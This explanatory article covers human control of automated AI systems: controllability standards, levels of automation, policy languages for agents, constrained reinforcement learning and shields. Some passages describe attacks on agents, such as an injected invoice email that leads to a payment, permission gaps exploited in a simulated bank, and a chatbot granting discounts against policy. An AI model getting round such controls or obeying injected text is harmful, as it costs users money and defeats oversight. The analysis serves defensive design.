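# Limits, human control and accountability in automated AI systems

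## What it means to control an automated system

An automated AI system uses machine learning to act or make decisions without a person performing each step. Examples include a robot arm that runs on a learned controller, a fraud model that retrains itself on last week's payments, and an agent, which is a program built on a language model that works through a task over many steps by calling tools such as a database or a payment service. Organisations that run such systems usually promise to keep them under human control, but "human control" can mean several different things.

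*Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026), a comparison of communities forming around AI agents, found that "human control" had no shared meaning. People concerned with deploying agents used it to mean constraints on what an agent executes, while socially oriented communities used it to mean legitimacy, identity and accountability. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collected definitions from older fields, which also differ. For soldiers, control is a commander's authority over subordinate units. For managers, it is the process of getting staff to carry out a strategy, and for engineers, it is manipulating an input to make an output behave as desired. The paper defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Anyone using this definition must state who is in control and at what level, since an airline,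 for example, can lose control of one reservation while still controlling its timetable.

### Directing, regulating and overriding

Suppose an airline runs a booking agent. A customer writes that she can no longer fly on Friday. Without involving an employee, the agent looks up her reservation, reads the fare rules, and calls either a function that moves her to another flight or one that cancels the booking and starts a refund.

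People can still control this agent in three ways. They direct it when they set its task, as the customer does by asking for a Saturday flight. They regulate it when they limit what it can do, for instance by capping refunds at $500. They override it when they replace its decision with their own. For example, a supervisor sees that the agent is about to cancel the whole family's booking instead of one ticket, and keeps the other three seats.

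Different people often hold these powers. The customer directs the agent but has no say over the refund ceiling. The policy staff who chose the ceiling may never read a conversation. The supervisor can save three seats without changing the task or any limit. Problems start when an organisation assumes that having one of these powers means having the others. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that granted discounts against company policy. The airline's rule on discounts did not constrain the software.

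### Controllability in ISO/IEC TS 8200

People can regulate or override a system only if it has been built to allow this. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification, provides the most detailed vocabulary for this. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The system must represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to act on them, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions to move from one state to another. A booking agent fails to meet these requirements if it has no working stop command, even if its logs are perfect, or if it stops on command but keeps no record of which bookings it has handled.

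A *state* is a stage or phase of operation. Nobody can supervise a language model's billions of internal parameters one by one, so designers map them onto a short list of states. The booking agent's states might be idle, reading a reservation, proposing a change, awaiting approval, executing, finished and suspended. ISO/IEC recommend that each state mean something to the business, that it last long enough for people to test it and act on it, that qualified people can observe it through logs or similar means, and that defined operations lead into it. Duration matters because a call to the cancellation function may finish in a fraction of a second, too quickly for a person to step in during "executing". Any human check therefore has to happen during "awaiting approval", and if the designers left that state out, a person has no chance to check the action. A *state transition* is the change from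 one state to another, and a controller's intervention is one of the conditions that can trigger it.

A *safe state* neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, and ISO/IEC count uncertain states as unsafe. If the agent sends a cancellation for a booking and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the booking may or may not still stand. The system is then in an unsafe state until someone finds out, even if it turns out that nothing went wrong.

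Suspending an agent does not automatically make it safe. If the supervisor halts it after it has cancelled the old flight but before it has booked the new one, the passenger has no seat. The specification also defines the remedy software engineers use for this, a *transaction*, which is a group of operations that the system performs completely or not at all. The worst case is an *out-of-control state*, an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute control instructions, perhaps because communication has failed, a component is defective or resources have run out.

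The *controller* is an authorised human or another external agent, which may be a program. For example, a monitor that freezes the booking agent after twenty cancellations in a minute is a controller. ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that realises the AI and one that realises the controllability, so the AI does not control itself. A line in the agent's own instructions telling it to ask before cancelling is therefore weaker than a separate program that holds back every cancellation until a supervisor approves it.

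Controllers act through *control points*, the parts of the interface where they can apply control, such as a switch, a function, or a component that receives signals. The booking agent might have a suspend button, an approval queue, a refund ceiling, and a permission setting on the cancellation function. The *span of control* is the subset of control points that serves a particular purpose. For stopping a wrongful cancellation, the span includes the suspend button and the approval queue but not the refund ceiling.

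*Engagement* occurs when a controller takes over a set of control points, and *disengagement* when a controller releases them. Together they make up a *transfer of control*. When the supervisor takes over the approval queue from the monitoring program, the booking stays the same, but the supervisor is now the one who can change it. How well people manage such transfers under time pressure is a separate empirical question.

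Every intervention also has a *cost of control*, which includes the resources it uses (time, energy, material) and any effects on the outside world. Suspending the agent for ten minutes on a quiet night does almost no harm, but during a snowstorm, when thousands of passengers are trying to rebook, it could do more harm than the error that prompted it.

All this describes what a controller can do, but not who the controller should be. ISO/IEC therefore present controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, so a system can be controllable even when nobody at the airline is paying attention.

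### The mathematical meaning

Control theory, the branch of mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, uses the same word for something stricter. There a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can drive it from any state to any other state in finite time. Take a system with two quantities, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and one input *u*:

```
x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + u(t)
x₂(t+1) = x₂(t)
```

The input can move *x*₁ anywhere but never affects *x*₂, so the system is not controllable. Changing the second line to x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + x₁(t) makes it controllable, although the input still acts directly only on *x*₁. Two steps are enough to reach any pair of values. The first input sets *x*₁ to the value that brings *x*₂ to its target one step later, and the second input sets *x*₁ to its own target.

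The booking agent fails this test, because once the airline has resold a cancelled seat and the plane has left, no command can put the original passenger on it. The agent may still satisfy TS 8200 completely, because the specification requires only that instructions cause transitions, and operators usually want a transition to a safe state. The specification is stricter in another respect, because ISO/IEC include in controllability the ability to work out a system's state from its outputs, which control theorists treat as a separate property called observability. The mathematical property does not depend on whether the party supplying the inputs has any authority to do so, or on what resources the inputs require. It also requires equations describing the system, and nobody has equations of this kind for a language model reading customers' messages.

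### In, on and over the loop

Practitioners more often describe control by the person's position relative to the loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person *in the loop* is a step in that cycle; for example, the agent prepares a cancellation and waits for a clerk to approve it. A person *on the loop* watches while the agent acts and steps in when something looks wrong. A person *over the loop* sets the parameters and reviews how the agent behaves across thousands of bookings.

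Usage varies, and the last two terms cause most of the confusion. DPEX Network's *Part I*, the opening article of a series on human oversight, distinguishes them much as above. Its examples of "on the loop" include fraud analysts who review a model's alerts, while "over the loop" refers to governance of the whole system. The second edition of the *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's data-protection authority, PDPC, uses "over the loop" for a supervisory role that includes much of what others call "on the loop". Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank followed that framework for its anti-money-laundering model and described its approach as human-over-the-loop because the model was free to classify transactions itself. Readers of such a label therefore have to find out which actions wait for a person.

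Even a correct label does not guarantee that a person controls the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that approval amounts to control only if the reviewer has good enough information to judge the action, enough time to study it, permission to intervene, and a working way to change what happens next. A clerk who sees only "Cancel booking? Yes/No" lacks the necessary information. An opinion piece in Singapore Law Watch argues that someone who receives hundreds of approval requests a day will eventually click without thinking.

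### Levels of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and proposed a finer scale, with ten levels for dividing work between a human operator and a computer. A later, plainly worded version appears in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) human-factors design standard. The right-hand column below applies that version to the booking agent.

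| Level | What the system does | The booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | A clerk finds a flight and rebooks by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Lists every flight with a free seat |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | Shows three that fit the fare |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends Saturday at 9:40 |
| 5 | Executes on approval | Rebooks once the clerk clicks |
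| 6 | Allows a limited time to veto | Rebooks in 60 seconds unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Executes, then informs | Rebooks and notifies the clerk |
| 8 | Informs only on request | Rebooks; the clerk can look it up |
| 9 | Informs only if the system decides to | Rebooks; reports cases it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Acts autonomously | Rebooks without involving any employee |

Up to level 5, nothing happens unless a person does it or approves it. At level 6, the system goes ahead unless someone objects. By level 9, the system that may have caused a problem also determines whether the supervisor hears about it. The FAA advise that where uncertainty and risk are greater, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4. The approval button that many agent products offer as their main safeguard is at level 5. There, the clerk can set off the cancellation with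 a careless click, whereas at level 4 she has to carry it out herself.

A single number, however, cannot show how automation varies within a system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. The booking agent might fetch reservations and interpret fare rules on its own, suggest a single option, and wait for approval before executing it. They also argued that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. The clerk who once rebooked passengers now checks rebookings, which may need different skills.

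More recent scales for agents are based on the person's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Each role gives the person less control than the one before. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, while a consultant may only be able to pause the agent and ask for changes. An approver handles blockers and consequential actions, provided the agent recognises which actions are consequential. An observer can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

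Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Their running example supports this, because the agent has the same model and tools at all five levels. They also separate autonomy from agency, which is an agent's capacity to act, including the tools it can use. Removing the cancellation function from the booking agent lowers its agency, while requiring a clerk to approve each cancellation lowers its autonomy but leaves the function in place. The "user" in their scheme may be another AI, so an agent certified as needing approval may not have a human approver.

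### Limits, oversight and accountability

A *limit* restricts what the system can do. For example, a $500 refund ceiling enforced by software applies even when nobody is on duty.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines *oversight* as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of an AI system, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Some oversight happens in real time, as when a supervisor blocks one cancellation, and some happens over weeks, as when developers notice a drift in the agent's decisions and retrain it. The paper warns of an illusion of human control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

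Other authors distinguish control from oversight differently. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt its behaviour, which makes oversight part of control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate the two and reserve "control" for operational measures that people take before or during an action. They would say that the supervisor who blocks a cancellation is exercising control, while Gaube and colleagues would call this oversight.

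*Accountability* is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It determines who must answer for an action afterwards. The prospect of having to answer may make people careful beforehand, but the duty does not itself block any action. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026) describes Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents as having separate steps for limiting agents' powers, making humans accountable and applying technical controls.

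A single failure at the airline could involve limits, human control and accountability. Suppose the agent misreads a schedule change and starts cancelling valid bookings. The refund ceiling works as written but stops none of the cancellations, because each booking is worth less than $500. After the fortieth cancellation, a supervisor notices the pattern and suspends the agent. The following week, a manager has to explain to the passengers, and perhaps to a regulator, why the airline capped the size of refunds but not the number of cancellations per hour. Whether that manager is the right person to answer for the failure depends on theories of responsibility and the airline's legal duties, which the ability to suspend the agent does not settle.

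## How limits are written down

The airline had set a refund ceiling but had no written limit on the number of cancellations, so the ceiling did not stop the wrongful ones. A governance specification is a written statement of what a system may do, must not do and must refer to a person. It can be prose, a table of permissions or code, and the looser the form, the more is left to interpretation when the agent acts.

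### From prose to permissions

The loosest form is a policy document in plain language that the operator puts in the model's instructions. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces one from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers. Before changing a booking, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes". It must refuse requests that break the policy, and hand the customer to a human only when a request is beyond its powers. Staff can read and amend such a document easily, and it can guide the agent in cases its writers did not list. Developers can also train a model on a rule document, but in both cases compliance depends on the model. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the airline policy in the test's successor, τ²-bench, states twice that the booking software does not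 check the cancellation rules. A cancellation that breaks a rule will therefore go through if the model overlooks that rule.

An allow list names the only tools an agent may use, while a deny list permits every tool except those it names. An allow list therefore excludes any new tool until a person adds it to the list. Neither list limits how the agent uses a permitted tool. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent her money last week. The agent needs the payment tool, but once the list permits it, the agent can send any amount to anyone.

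Least-privilege permissions are narrower and give the agent only the authority its current task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies this principle to the tools an agent can see, the arguments it can pass to them and the data it gets back. The booking agent might receive permission to cancel one named reservation, issued when needed and valid for ten minutes. A timed permission can outlast its task or expire halfway through, so the review also recommends limits on the number of uses and fresh checks as the work proceeds.

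A budget caps a running total of money, time or computing. If the only limit is $500 per refund, the booking agent can still pay out $499 two hundred times, or $99,800. A daily budget of $5,000 would stop it after ten such refunds. Information is harder to limit this way. An assistant with separate permissions to read a calendar, a location history and an inbox can combine what it reads to infer a relationship that none of the three reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems.

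An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle may drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. It restricts circumstances rather than individual actions. A car approved for dry motorways in daylight must hand over to a driver or reach a safe stop when those conditions end, so its designers must define "dry" in terms the car can measure. An airline could similarly let its automated booking agent rebook passengers unsupervised on ordinary days but not during a snowstorm.

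### Rules in a purpose-built language

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as an attempt to use a tool, a change in the surroundings or the end of a task. The check is a list of conditions that must all be true before the rule takes effect. The enforcement can stop the agent, ask the user, run a substitute action or make the model re-examine its plan.

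Their introductory example is a request to send $100 to Bob. The user means her son, but she may also have a new colleague called Bob, so the rule asks her to confirm any transfer to someone who is not a verified family member. A rule for the booking agent could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_cancellation
trigger cancel_reservation
check
    !is_refundable
    !is_insured
enforce user_inspection
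end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent tries to cancel a booking that is neither refundable nor insured, it pauses until a person decides. The rule is readable, but its conditions are separate pieces of program code, so a policy officer who approves the rule without seeing how `is_insured` works has approved only part of it.

Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for three kinds of agent. They report that the rules caught over 90% of the unsafe programs when a coding agent was given 750 risky requests, but on inspection they judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs to be harmless. For a robot agent, the rate of hazardous outcomes fell to zero in all ten categories of danger, having been as high as 79% for breaking and dropping things. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything outside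 a list of objects that may get wet, covered 96 scenarios. An automated car complied in every run of eight scenarios taken from earlier driving violations. Parsing and checking a rule took a few milliseconds, while the coding and robot agents' tasks took 10 to 25 seconds.

The rules were written from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so these results show that the language can express rules against known hazards. The results are much weaker evidence about hazards that nobody has described.

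### Permitted sequences and remembered values

A rule about a single action can miss harm caused by a combination of actions. An agent may have good reason to read a confidential file and good reason to email a supplier, but doing both can leak the file. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) address this by recording which earlier events could have influenced each action. Their rules, written in the logic language Datalog, can then block an outgoing email that depends on both an untrusted document and a secret one.

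Sapien, an October 2026 system, instead specifies which sequences of tool calls the agent may make. A language model writes a new policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The notation has symbols for "then", "or", "repeat" and "both, in any interleaving", and it can store a call's result under a name for later checks. Suppose the customer with reservation K7Q2 asks to move to Saturday. In Sapien's notation, the policy might be:

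```
get_reservation(id="K7Q2")
. search_flights(day="Saturday")@found
. book_flight(flight=PREDICATE(in_results))
. cancel_reservation(id="K7Q2")
```

Each dot means "then", and `@found` stores the search results. The function `in_results` checks that the agent's chosen flight is among them. The agent therefore cannot invent a flight, cancel another customer's reservation or cancel the old seat before booking the new one. Booking comes before cancelling because Sapien permits any valid beginning of a sequence and cannot force the agent to finish. If the agent stops after the third step, the passenger has two seats, which is easier to fix than having none.

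To enforce the policy, Sapien turns it into a map of states and tracks every state the agent could be in, along with the values stored on the way. If two searches could each match either of two steps, it keeps both interpretations until a later call rules one out. It blocks any call that no remaining interpretation permits.

Tiffany and colleagues evaluated Sapien by assuming that an attacker had completely taken over the agent, then checking whether the policy left any way to reach the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of mostly short tasks, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83–87% for allow lists. On Toolathlon's longer tasks, where the attacks misused tools the task required, it ruled out 65% of 212 attacks, compared with 32% for allow lists. Most of the remaining attacks worked through content, such as false statements in a file the agent was allowed to write,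 which a rule about which files it may write can't detect.

Writing policies this precise takes time and can prevent agents from completing tasks. One model took an average of 148 seconds to write a policy for a Toolathlon task. With a policy, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without one. Some failures occurred because the policy writer guessed at data it had not seen. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

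### Whose authority the agent carries

Even a precise rule about cancellations leaves open whose permission the agent is using. A customer may cancel only her own booking, while the airline may cancel anyone's. If the agent signs in to the booking system with the airline's credentials, the system receives a valid login but cannot identify which customer made the request.

Surapani and colleagues trace authority from the human user through the operator, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tool that acts, and argue that this authority should narrow at every handover. If the booking agent asks a second agent to find Saturday flights, that agent needs permission to read timetables and nothing else. One technique uses access tokens called macaroons. Before passing one on, the main agent can add restrictions such as a time limit, a maximum number of uses or a named recipient. In practice,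 the second agent often gets only a summary of the task and a general credential, so the final tool can identify the program calling it but has no record of what the user agreed to.

This makes agents prone to the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone without the authority to take an action gets a program with that authority to take it for them. In the review's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. Every login along the way is genuine, and the sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential.

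Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found a similar weakness when they tested Progent, a system that writes permissions from each user's request. Sixteen attacks in a simulated bank succeeded, and twelve of them exploited two requests, one to pay a bill "like last month" and one to pay the bill in a named file. Neither request gave an account number, so the permissions could not exclude the attacker's. Yu and colleagues' own rule, taken from a standing policy, allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before. It stopped the attacks but also blocked payment of the genuine bill in the named file, because the account number appeared only there.

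A stricter design gives each component references only to the things it may use, and no general credential. An agent that holds only a reference to read one inbox has no payment authority for a malicious email to exploit. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that follows this design all the way from the user to the tool.

### Turning a sentence into a predicate

Suppose the airline's policy says that non-refundable bookings may not be cancelled unless insured. A programmer can turn this into a predicate, a test that is either true or false, over two fields in the booking database:

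```
block cancel(b) if b.refundable = false and b.insured = false
```

The main advantage of a rule that reads recorded data is that it doesn't depend on the customer's account of the facts. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a test case in which the customer gives a false booking time to obtain a cancellation the policy forbids. A model may accept the false time, but a rule that reads the recorded time would still block the cancellation.

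The translation also loses things, starting with cases where the record is incomplete. The programmer could have written the rule as "block until the booking is refundable or insured", which sounds equivalent. Yu and colleagues show that the two forms behave differently when a fact is missing:

| Fare | Insurance field | Block if known to be uninsured | Block until known to be insured |
|---|---|---|---|
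| Refundable | Any value | Allows | Allows |
| Non-refundable | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| Non-refundable | No | Blocks | Blocks |
| Non-refundable | Empty | Allows | Blocks |

The code has to settle the last row, which the English sentence leaves open. Yu and colleagues' compiler favours the second form for rules about confirmation and authorisation, because that form stops the action when a fact is missing.

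The predicate also separates one sentence from those around it. *Think Before You Act* (2026) explains that any one of four conditions permits a cancellation under the benchmark's airline policy. A refusal in *LedgerAgent* (2026) is based on several of them together: the booking was basic economy, more than 24 hours old and uninsured, and the airline had not cancelled a flight. A program that enforced only the insurance sentence would wrongly refuse a customer whose flight the airline had cancelled.

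The predicate also reduces "insured" from a contract with conditions to a yes or no. Yu and colleagues gave a language model the full policy and asked it to review calls that their hand-written rules had passed. One of the calls it objected to was a cancellation for a reason the insurance did not cover. The database may show that a customer has insurance, but her reason for cancelling is in the conversation. An experienced clerk might also ask a manager to make an exception for a bereaved passenger, but the predicate cannot refer a case to a person unless its author adds a step for doing so.

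### Rules that need judgement

Reddy and colleagues call a rule *state-decidable* if a program can check it from the current records and the details of the proposed action, as it can with the insurance predicate. They exclude rules that require someone to resolve an ambiguity, interpret the law or exercise judgement.

"Waive the fee only if the customer is distressed" is an excluded kind of rule. The airline could add a "distressed" box to the database, and the software could check it perfectly, but someone would still have to decide when to tick it. The airline could also use a substitute such as "has mentioned a death or a hospital", which is easier to check but misses distressed customers who say little and favors anyone who knows what to say. Sapien allows a third option, which is to ask a language model a narrow yes-or-no question. Malicious text may fool that model, so Sapien uses its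 answer only as an additional restriction, and even a wrong "yes" does not let the agent make a call that the rest of the policy forbids.

Many rules fall between these cases because they concern the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) estimates that about two thirds of the requirements in the benchmark's airline policy are procedural, such as those on consent, summaries and the order of steps. A program can record that the customer said "yes", but checking consent also requires establishing what she agreed to. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of an unguarded agent's changes to airline bookings broke the policy if each "yes" covers one change, but only 36.8% did if one "yes" covers everything the agent has just proposed. The agent's behaviour is the same in both counts, so nearly half of the violations under the first reading depend on how the confirmation rule is interpreted.

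### Conflicts, gaps and changes

Two sensible rules can conflict, as when one lets gold members cancel any booking and another forbids cancellation after the first flight has departed. Palumbo and colleagues resolve such conflicts by giving prohibitions priority. If no prohibition applies but a permission does, the action goes ahead. If neither applies, the system uses a default chosen by the operator. An "allow" default permits every action the rules don't cover, while a "deny" default refuses them all, which may leave a stranded passenger waiting for a person to help.

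Prohibitions can also block each other. For example, an agent might be barred from looking up a booking until it has verified the customer, and from verifying the customer until it has looked up the booking. Each rule is reasonable, but together they stop the agent from doing either. Yu and colleagues' software checks rules one at a time, and they acknowledge that it accepts a pair like this.

The power to change a rule matters as much as the rule itself. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantees do not cover any policy that lets the agent change the policy or the software that enforces it. A rule's effect can also change while its text stays the same. If the airline approves an agent to read calendars and someone later connects a payment tool, the agent gains new powers. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend fresh approval whenever tools or their descriptions change.

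Users can unknowingly let others write an agent's rules. If a user tells an agent to complete the tasks on a web page, Sapien reads the page and writes further permissions from it. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user has delegated the instructions to that page, but anyone who can edit the page can then extend what the agent may do.

### Rules drafted by language models

Writing rules by hand is slow, so several groups have language models draft them. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model produced 16 prohibitions from the airline policy in a single call, and they gave the expected answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. Wang and colleagues got more mixed results when they asked OpenAI's o1 model to write AgentSpec rules. For the robot agent, 95.6% of the actions those rules blocked were hazardous, but the rules missed about 29% of hazardous actions.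 When told to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its traffic rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. In one of the failures, it applied a speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane.

Yu and colleagues counted the defects in rules that a model drafted from written policies. Their compiler, NOMOS, had the model extract 79 candidate rules from the airline policy and 53 from a retail policy. Before merging duplicates, NOMOS repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules because they could not work as written. For example, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the user first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the tools that perform it. Simple checks against the list of tools caught this error.

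They did not catch a rule that worked but meant the opposite of its source. A telecom policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests made during successful tasks.

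Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, go further and require a mathematical proof. A language model turns the user's request into a short program that allows or blocks actions, and separately writes a list of constraints the program must satisfy. VeriGuard then asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available, and tests the program on sample cases. Finally, a verification tool called Nagini tries to prove a statement of this form:

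```
{conditions before} program {conditions after}
```

The statement means that whenever the first conditions hold, running the program makes the second ones true. For the insurance rule, it could be that the program returns "block" if a booking is non-refundable and uninsured. If the proof fails, the tool reports an error and the model revises its work.

In tests with four language models, VeriGuard reduced successful attacks to zero. A simpler guard, which asked a language model to judge each action, did too, but VeriGuard let agents complete more of their legitimate tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63%, compared with 40% under the simpler guard. Successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the proof stage, so the experiment does not show how much security the proof adds.

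The proof also covers only some of the steps between the policy and the agent's action. While the agent runs, another language model extracts the facts that the verified program needs, and it can get them wrong. A model also writes the constraints. If it writes "non-refundable *or* uninsured" where the airline meant "and", Nagini can prove that the program matches the wrong constraint, and the agent will refuse to cancel refundable bookings that are uninsured. Miculicich and colleagues therefore leave it to the user to confirm that the constraints match what they intended.

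## Building limits into a learning system

A written rule can block a system's actions from outside, or it can shape what the system learns to do. Much of the theory behind the second approach comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually adjusts its *policy*, the field's term for how the program chooses an action in each situation.

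### A limit on the average

A program that maximises one number tends to sacrifice whatever the number leaves out. If a warehouse robot earns reward only for deliveries, it may learn to pass close to people because that saves time. The developer could subtract a penalty for every near miss, but would have to guess its size. Too small a penalty won't change the robot's behaviour, while too large a penalty may keep it from ever leaving its bay.

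A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the two quantities apart. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit, *d*:

```
maximise    E[total reward]
subject to  E[total cost] ≤ d
```

E stands for the expected value, which is the average over many runs.

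Suppose the robot can work a shift in two ways. The fast policy earns 10 and causes 4 near misses, while the slow policy earns 6 and causes none. The warehouse allows an average of 1 near miss per shift. If the robot uses the fast policy in a share *p* of its shifts, it averages earnings of 6 + 4*p* and 4*p* near misses per shift. The limit therefore allows *p* to be at most one quarter, so the best mix earns 7 on average.

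To find this mix, mathematicians fold the limit into the objective by putting a price, λ, on each unit of cost above the limit. The result is the Lagrangian, and λ is its multiplier:

```
L(p, λ) = 6 + 4p − λ(4p − 1)
```

With a penalty of 1 per near miss, a fast shift is worth 10 − 4 = 6, the same as a slow one. With a lower penalty the robot would always work fast, and with a higher one it would always work slowly. A mixture can be optimal only at λ = 1, and the limit then fixes its proportions. The multiplier also measures how much the best average reward rises for each additional near miss allowed. Raising the limit from 1 near miss to 2 would raise that reward from 7 to 8.

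Developers rarely know the right price in advance, so the training program searches for it. After each run it raises the price if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below:

```
λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))
```

Here η is the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and a starting price of zero, the first eight shifts go like this:

| Shift | Price before | Better policy at that price | Near misses | Price after |
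|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Fast | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Fast | 4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Fast | 4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | Fast | 4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | Slow | 0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | Slow | 0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | Either (here slow) | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.9 | Fast | 4 | 1.2 |

From shift 5 onwards the pattern repeats, with three slow shifts for every fast one, which is the right mix. But the robot caused 16 near misses in its first four shifts, when the limit allowed 4. Learning the penalty in a real warehouse means breaking the limit there, which is one reason to train in simulation. The developer must also deploy the mixture of slow and fast policies. If she saves only the policy from shift 8, the robot will have four near misses every shift.

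Even the correct mix meets the limit of one near miss per shift only on average, because three quarters of shifts have none and one quarter have four. An average may be good enough for battery wear, but it does little to protect someone who works in the warehouse during a fast shift. The developer can choose a stricter limit and accept a lower reward. If at most 5% of shifts may exceed one near miss, the robot can work fast one shift in twenty, for a reward of 6.2. If no shift may exceed one, the robot must always work slowly, for a reward of 6.

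The calculation also depends on information about the world. When developers know all the transition probabilities, they can compute the best policy directly. Otherwise, the program estimates costs from its runs. In both cases, the limit holds for conditions like those in the model or the runs. It covers only measured costs, so a near miss that no sensor registers does not count toward it.

### Blocking steps that lead to danger

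Developers can restrict every step a learning system takes by putting a *shield* around it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to compute a shield automatically from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". Such a rule could be "after an alarm, never enter the loading bay until a person resets the alarm".

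Software first translates the rule into a *safety automaton*. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines this as a finite set of states, a starting state, a subset of states that count as safe, a list of possible events, and a function that determines the next state after each event. The loading-bay rule needs three states: no alarm, alarm active, and rule broken. The automaton's current state keeps track of relevant earlier events, which a check on a single action would not do.

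The shield also needs a simplified model of the surroundings, because an action can break no rule and still make a violation unavoidable. Suppose a robot is moving at one cell per step, with two free cells between it and a wall. At each step it can change its speed by one, and then it moves. If it speeds up to two, it ends the step right next to the wall. It has broken no rule yet, but on the next step it can slow only to one, so it will hit the wall.

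The software finds such traps by working backwards. It first removes every state that breaks the rule. It then removes every state from which no action is sure to avoid the removed ones, and repeats this second step until there are no more states to remove. The shield permits only actions that keep the robot among the remaining states. In the example, it blocks speeding up but allows the robot to hold its speed or brake.

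A shield can offer the learner only safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones in all their scenarios, and usually learned better. The shield's guarantee does not depend on how the learner works internally, which is useful when the learner is a neural network that nobody can fully explain.

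The shield's protection depends on the model. If brakes always work in the model, the shield lets the robot roll up to the wall at one cell per step and brake at the last moment. On a wet floor, the same shield permits a collision. Alshiekh and colleagues say the method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. A designer can account for wet floors by making the brakes sometimes fail in the model, but the shield will then keep the robot further from the wall on dry days too.

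Rules can also change while a system is running. A warehouse may close an aisle at noon, and a shield computed for the morning's rule gives no protection there. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) addresses cases like this, where the safety rule has parameters that can take different values.

### Limits on continuous motion

Real robots don't move in cells, and a fine enough grid of positions, speeds and angles soon has too many states to search. *Control barrier functions* handle continuous motion instead. The designer chooses a function *h* of the system's state that is zero or positive wherever the system is safe. The controller must then satisfy a condition on how fast *h* may fall:

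```
dh/dt ≥ −α × h
```

The maximum speed at which the system may approach the edge of the safe region falls as it gets closer. At the edge, where *h* is zero, the system must not move outwards at all.

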